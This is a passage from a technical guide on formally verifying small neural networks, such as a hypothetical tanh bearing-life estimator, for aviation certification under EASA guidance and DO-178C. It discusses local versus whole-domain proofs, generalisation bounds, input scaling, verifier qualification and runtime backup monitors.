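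None of these systems yet produces a complete, independently checkable proof for a tanh network. TorchLean comes closest because it can propagate bounds through smooth units, but it relies on the numerical library Arb/FLINT, which Lean does not verify, for guaranteed values of functions such as tanh. For now, the best check on an important result is a second verifier that shares no bound computation with the first. For example, dReal could check α,β-CROWN's answer on a small tanh network. SuperSimple would be a weaker check because it would repeat any mistake in auto_LiRPA, which α,β-CROWN also uses.

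## An approval file for a safety-related network

A proof helps to put a neural network on an aircraft only if the certifier accepts it as evidence. Aviation authorities have published more about this than regulators in most other industries. Their most useful worked example is *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace published in April 2023. EASA uses "learning assurance" to mean the evidence that training has produced a model fit for its purpose.

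### The bearing estimator

The network in ForMuLA estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, a quantity known as remaining useful life. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimate supports maintenance on the ground. Collins also contributed three estimators of this kind to the verification competition. They are convolutional networks of different sizes with ReLU units, not tanh, and their input is a window of recent sensor readings. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property for them:

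- **Robustness:** the estimate stays close to its original value when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. More wear, for example, should not lead to a longer predicted life.
- **If-then:** when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

The requirements behind the first two properties cover every possible input, and existing tools cannot verify that for a network of this kind. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, therefore replaced each global property with many local ones, one around each test point. They combined bound propagation with simulations that search for counterexamples. Their proofs hold near the test points. The paper leaves to future work the evidence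 that these points adequately represent all other inputs, and a bound on the error from assuming that they do.

The step is large because regions in which only 16 inputs vary and the others stay fixed have no volume in the full input space, however many we verify. EASA also lists the limited scalability of the tools as an unsolved problem, and ForMuLA recommends no particular tool.

The estimator was a low-stakes first case. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that airlines can use health monitoring on the ground to change maintenance schedules only for tasks that do not affect safety. Ladner and colleagues mention that the same kind of estimate could also inform pilots during flight, where a wrong answer would matter more.

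### Where the software rules stop fitting

Certifiers judge airborne software mainly by the standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Its software levels run from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error has no effect on safety. Engineers test the program against its requirements, with inputs inside and outside the normal range. At the higher levels, they also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and measure how much of the code the tests execute.

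*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) points out that the last two activities reveal almost nothing about a neural network. The code of a tanh network is a few loops of multiplications and additions. Apart from any branches inside the tanh routine, a single test executes every line, so coverage reaches 100% without revealing unintended behaviour or missing training data. Tracing fails too, because no single weight or line of code represents a design choice made to meet a requirement.

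A formal methods supplement, DO-333 in the United States and ED-216 in Europe, already allows proofs to replace some tests. EUROCAE's *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012) sets out how the objectives and required records change when a project uses formal methods. Under the supplement, an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, and engineers have to justify every assumption behind it. They can also apply formal analysis to the compiled program. According to FAS, the forum that answers questions about these standards, the objectives for verifying the compiled program then stay the same, but an extra objective applies to checking the verification results. Some tests on the target hardware are still necessary.

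So if an engineer can write a requirement as an inequality, a proof of it fits the existing rules. But engineers convey most of what a network should do through training data rather than writing it down, and DO-178C has no method for judging whether data are a complete requirement.

Cofer suggested two kinds of network to start with. At level D, where a failure has only minor effects, a certifier might treat the network as a black box and rely on tests and a description of its operating domain, data sets and basic architecture. Cofer's example is a "3-layer feed-forward neural network with tanh activation functions, trained with PyTorch". For more critical functions, up to level A, Cofer would accept only networks with a few scalar sensor inputs whose limits are known, which excludes images. The applicant would also have to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods,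 other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data.

### What EASA asks for

EASA (2026) summarised its expectations in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. An applicant has to define what the system is for, where it may operate and what it must not be used for. The amount of evidence should match the risk, and the evidence has to connect to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft and cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. EASA also wants to know how the applicant selected and labelled the data, how the model generalises, how robust it is, and how the operator will notice if its performance declines in service.

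According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the operating domain defines the conditions under which the model has to work as expected and guides data collection. An error in the domain therefore affects both the proofs and the training data, so comparing them may not expose it.

Aviation engineers use some familiar words differently. In Cofer's outline of the planned industry standard, "stability" means that small disturbances around a training point cause only small changes in the output. This is close to local robustness and unrelated to Lyapunov functions. "Robustness" refers to inputs near the edge of the operating domain, and "generalisation" refers to inputs inside the domain but between the training points.

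#### The rules in late 2026

EASA's main text is a 283-page concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but applicants can work with it until formal rules exist. EASA proposed a third issue on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

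The rules are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that responds to the European Union's AI Act. EASA intends it as a framework that other areas of aviation can adopt later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal.

Industry is writing its own process standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Committee slides from SAE International (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the end of December 2026. In November 2026, *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* described the assurance rules for health-monitoring software as still being written.

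In the United States, the FAA-sponsored research report *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023) is not official guidance, but it builds on a useful idea called the overarching properties. The applicant argues that the defined behaviour is what people need (intent), that the system behaves as defined (correctness), and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Formal verification mostly addresses correctness. It helps with innocuity if someone can state the harm as a property, but it assumes that the defined behaviour meets the intent.

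The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods for neural networks in any field, not only aviation. It organises robustness assessment around stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, so most of the properties discussed so far have a standard name.

### A file for a network with five inputs

A hypothetical tanh network estimates the remaining life of a pump bearing from vibration, temperature, load, shaft speed and hours since overhaul. The inputs and output are all scaled to between 0 and 1. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units each and 1,281 parameters in total. In this example, the crew sees the estimate during flight, which makes the network safety-related. The table lists each demand with the best proof that present methods could provide.

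| Demand | Strongest proof available | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Defined operating domain | Each property holds for the whole box of permitted inputs | Whether real flights stay inside the box |
| Requirements linked to aircraft safety | Output ranges, if-then rules and monotonicity over the whole box | Whether these are the right rules, and whether some are missing |
| Data quality | None about the network; a program can check formats, limits and duplicates | Whether the data represent real bearings and the recorded lifetimes are correct |
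| Generalisation | A limit on the error between data points | How sharply the true lifetime can change, which has to come from physics |
| Small disturbances | A limit on the slope over the whole box | How large real sensor errors are |
| Edge of the domain | The same properties on a slightly larger box | What happens beyond it, for instance when a sensor breaks |
| Implemented code | An allowance for rounding error | Compiler faults, hardware faults and tests on the target processor |
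| Qualified tools | A proof record that a second program checks, so far incomplete for tanh | Qualifying the checker, or the verifier itself |
| Monitoring in service | A proof that the input limits are checked correctly, as for other software | Slow changes that stay inside the limits |

### A thousand local proofs

Suppose an approval file contains proofs that the network is safe within ε = 0.01 of each of 1,000 test points. Each proof covers a box 0.02 wide in each of the five inputs, with a volume of 0.02⁵, or 3.2 billionths of the domain. Together the boxes cover at most 3.2 millionths of the domain, and less if they overlap or extend past its edge. With fewer inputs, the same 1,000 proofs would cover a much larger share.

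| Inputs | Largest share of the domain that 1,000 boxes can cover |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.016% |
| 5 | 0.00032% |

Random testing does better on this measure. If a million random inputs all pass, we can be 95% confident that at most about three in a million inputs fail. The local proofs give certainty, but only for three in a million inputs.

A larger ε doesn't solve the problem. With ε = 0.125, 1,024 evenly spaced boxes fill the domain exactly, but each spans a quarter of the range of every input. The estimate should change considerably over that distance, so requiring it to stay nearly constant would be wrong. A property for the whole domain has to allow for legitimate change, as a slope limit or an if-then rule does.

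Such a property can often be proved for a network with five inputs. Suppose an output limit holds everywhere with a margin of 0.01. By the earlier estimate for linear bounds, boxes about √0.01 = 0.1 wide are small enough, and 10⁵ of them fill the domain. The short bounding program from the two-input example needs about 14,000 multiplications per box for this network, or 1.4 billion in total. A million tests take 1.2 billion multiplications, so a proof that covers the whole domain takes roughly as much computation as a statistical statement from those tests. If the network bends sharply and needs boxes half as wide, the number of boxes rises 32-fold to 3.2 million, which is still manageable. The bearing estimator in ForMuLA has far too many inputs for this method.

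The proved boxes may contain far more than three in a million future inputs, even though they fill only that fraction of the volume. Most combinations of inputs never occur (a bearing under heavy load also runs hot, for example), and test points from real flights lie where future flights are likely to be. But the proofs don't establish how many more inputs the boxes contain, and a certifier most needs evidence about the unusual combinations between the clusters of test points.

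#### The error between data points

A range limit doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents work at Collins on bounding the error on unseen inputs with mathematical certainty instead of a statistical confidence level. A simple bound of this kind shows what information it needs. Let f be the network and T the true function, and let x₀ be the data point nearest to x. If x₀ is at most r away and the network's error there is e, then

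|f(x) − T(x)| ≤ e + (L_f + L_T)·r

where L_f and L_T limit how fast the two functions can change. A verifier can prove L_f. With a grid of ten data points per axis, or 100,000 in all, r is 0.05 when distance means the largest change in any input. If both slope limits are 2, the error between the points can exceed e by 0.2, a fifth of the output range. Reducing this to 0.02 takes 100 points per axis, or 10 billion.

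If a simulator or a table of known answers supplies the data, 100,000 points are easy to obtain. For bearings, measuring each true lifetime requires running a bearing until it fails. Two bearings with identical readings can also last for different times, so there may be no single function T to compare the network with. A proof can then establish limits on how the estimate behaves, but its accuracy has to be assessed statistically.

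### From a sentence to a region of inputs

Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), as cited by Szász and colleagues, call the difference between the theoretical network and the deployed program the "implementation gap". There is an equally important gap between a requirement written in words and the region of inputs given to the verifier.

One requirement might be that the estimate must not be too optimistic when a bearing is close to failure. "Close to failure" describes the condition of the metal, which is not one of the network's inputs. An engineer might replace it with "vibration above 0.8 and temperature above 0.7", and replace "too optimistic" with "above 50 hours". A verifier can prove the resulting if-then rule for every input in that region. But if a bearing cracks without much vibration or heat, its readings fall outside the region, and the network could predict 2,000 hours without violating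 the rule.

*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* has the same limit, although it uses a tree of fuzzy rules designed to be easier to verify. The tree's structure is meant to guarantee a rule about the end of life, but that rule applies to the damage the tree has estimated, so it doesn't cover a failure the tree doesn't detect. The paper lists this rule and three other properties as candidates for proof and reports that no solver has yet checked them.

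Scaling the inputs can hide a poor choice of ε. If temperature runs from 20 to 120 °C, ε = 0.01 allows an error of 1 °C, so the local proof is too weak for a thermometer that is accurate only to 2 °C. If the hours since overhaul run from 0 to 10,000, the same ε makes the proof needlessly strict, because it has to cover a 100-hour error in a counter that makes none.

Each input can have its own limit, and it helps to state these limits in physical units. Scaling is linear, so one can fold it into the first layer:

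```python
# vibration (mm/s), temperature (°C), load (kN), speed (rpm), hours
lo = torch.tensor([0., 20., 0., 0., 0.])
hi = torch.tensor([20., 120., 50., 3000., 10000.])
W, b = bearing[0].weight.data, bearing[0].bias.data
first = nn.Linear(5, 32)
first.weight.data = W / (hi - lo)
first.bias.data = b - W @ (lo / (hi - lo))
physical = nn.Sequential(first, *bearing[1:])
```

Here `bearing` is the trained network, and in exact arithmetic it agrees with `physical`. The property file for `physical` uses degrees and hours, so a bearing specialist can check it without knowing how the software team scaled the data.

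Boxes also don't capture how errors are correlated. If a vibration sensor drifts, every reading in a time window moves in the same direction, whereas a box lets each reading move independently. So the proof has to cover many patterns that cannot happen, and it may fail because of one of them. But if the property varies only 16 readings and the drift affects 50, the proof doesn't cover the drift.

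Some benchmarks in the 2026 competition move part of the requirement into the network because the older VNN-LIB format could not express it. One checks whether a network's solutions for a power grid respect the physical limits of the lines. These limits involve sines and cosines, so the benchmark's designers attached a second component to the network that calculates the violations, and the verifier analyses both together. A mistake in that component would make the requirement wrong, even though the component looks like part of the network.

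For images, the region is hard to define. In another benchmark, an aircraft steers along a taxiway using a camera. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark's designers placed an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network has only four inputs, instead of an impractical number of pixels: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The resulting proof covers every picture the generator can produce within those limits, but it doesn't cover a wet runway at sunset if the generator can't produce one.

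### Qualifying the verifier

Under DO-178C, a project has to qualify any tool that replaces or automates a required step if nobody checks its output. EASA's 2026 paper applies the same principle to AI-based tools, so an independent check of every output can make qualification unnecessary, and otherwise the qualification effort should match the risk.

A verifier can miss an error in the aircraft's software but cannot introduce one, so DO-178C places it in a less demanding category than a compiler or code generator whose output nobody checks. If the proof only replaces tests of the same property, the lowest qualification level is sufficient. At that level, the project defines what the tool has to do and shows that it does so in its intended use. If the project also relies on the proof to skip other verification or development steps, level A and B software requires the next higher qualification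 level, which adds evidence about how the tool was developed.

Research verifiers fit poorly into this scheme. Qualification applies to a specific version of a tool used in a specific way, but the leading tools change every year and their teams adjust the settings for each benchmark. The bug in auto_LiRPA's average pooling shows why a certifier would want tests with known answers for every layer type in the network. A tanh network with two hidden layers needs only matrix products, additions and tanh, so this test suite could be fairly small. The tool's description also has to include the usual assumption that arithmetic is exact.

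A project could qualify a small proof checker instead of the verifier. This would suit software that changes often, because only the checker has to stay the same. A project can't do this for a tanh network until a checker can handle the complete proof.

### How much a proof can replace

The case for proofs is strongest for functions that engineers could also program conventionally. Cofer mentions fuel measurement, the choice of flight level and collision avoidance as applications with simple operating domains. Here a network mainly saves memory or computing time, and the existing table or formula defines the correct answer. A verifier can compare the network with that table or formula one input box at a time, and the aircraft can keep the original for any box where the proof fails. The requirement is then as good as the one the certifier has already accepted.

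Testing alone cannot show that a network meets the highest safety level, where the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. A proof over a few inputs removes at least one cause of failure from that calculation, so it is worth doing even if it covers only part of the approval file.

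Verification can also uncover faults that matter to a pilot. Cofer and two co-workers used Marabou to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Marabou could reveal this fault only because somebody thought to check the case of oncoming aircraft.

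Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that it helps where networks are most useful. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) cites perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. There is no table of right answers for a runway in fog, and the input has too many dimensions to cover. Whatever a verifier proves about such a network, the certifier still has to judge whether the training images resemble those the aircraft will encounter, and a thick file of local proofs could distract from that question.

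The sceptics are right about perception, but their argument is much weaker for the five-input network. Proofs can cover that network's whole domain, and aviation engineers already handle the remaining questions about sensors, thresholds and data for conventional software. Proofs can replace most of the tests that look for forbidden outputs, but engineers still need a bearing specialist to decide which outputs to forbid and measurements to show how long bearings last.

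Engineers can also design the aircraft to tolerate a wrong answer from the network. In a collision-avoidance demonstration by Collins, a monitor compared the network's planned path with that of a conventional backup planner and could switch to the backup, even when the engineers installed a deliberately defective network. The certifier needs strong evidence for the monitor, the switch and the backup, all of which can be ordinary software. For the bearing, the backup could be a fixed overhaul interval that the estimate may shorten but never extend. An optimistic error would then leave the aircraft no less safe than under the fixed schedule. But the airline would give up the longer intervals that are one of the main reasons for using such an estimator.
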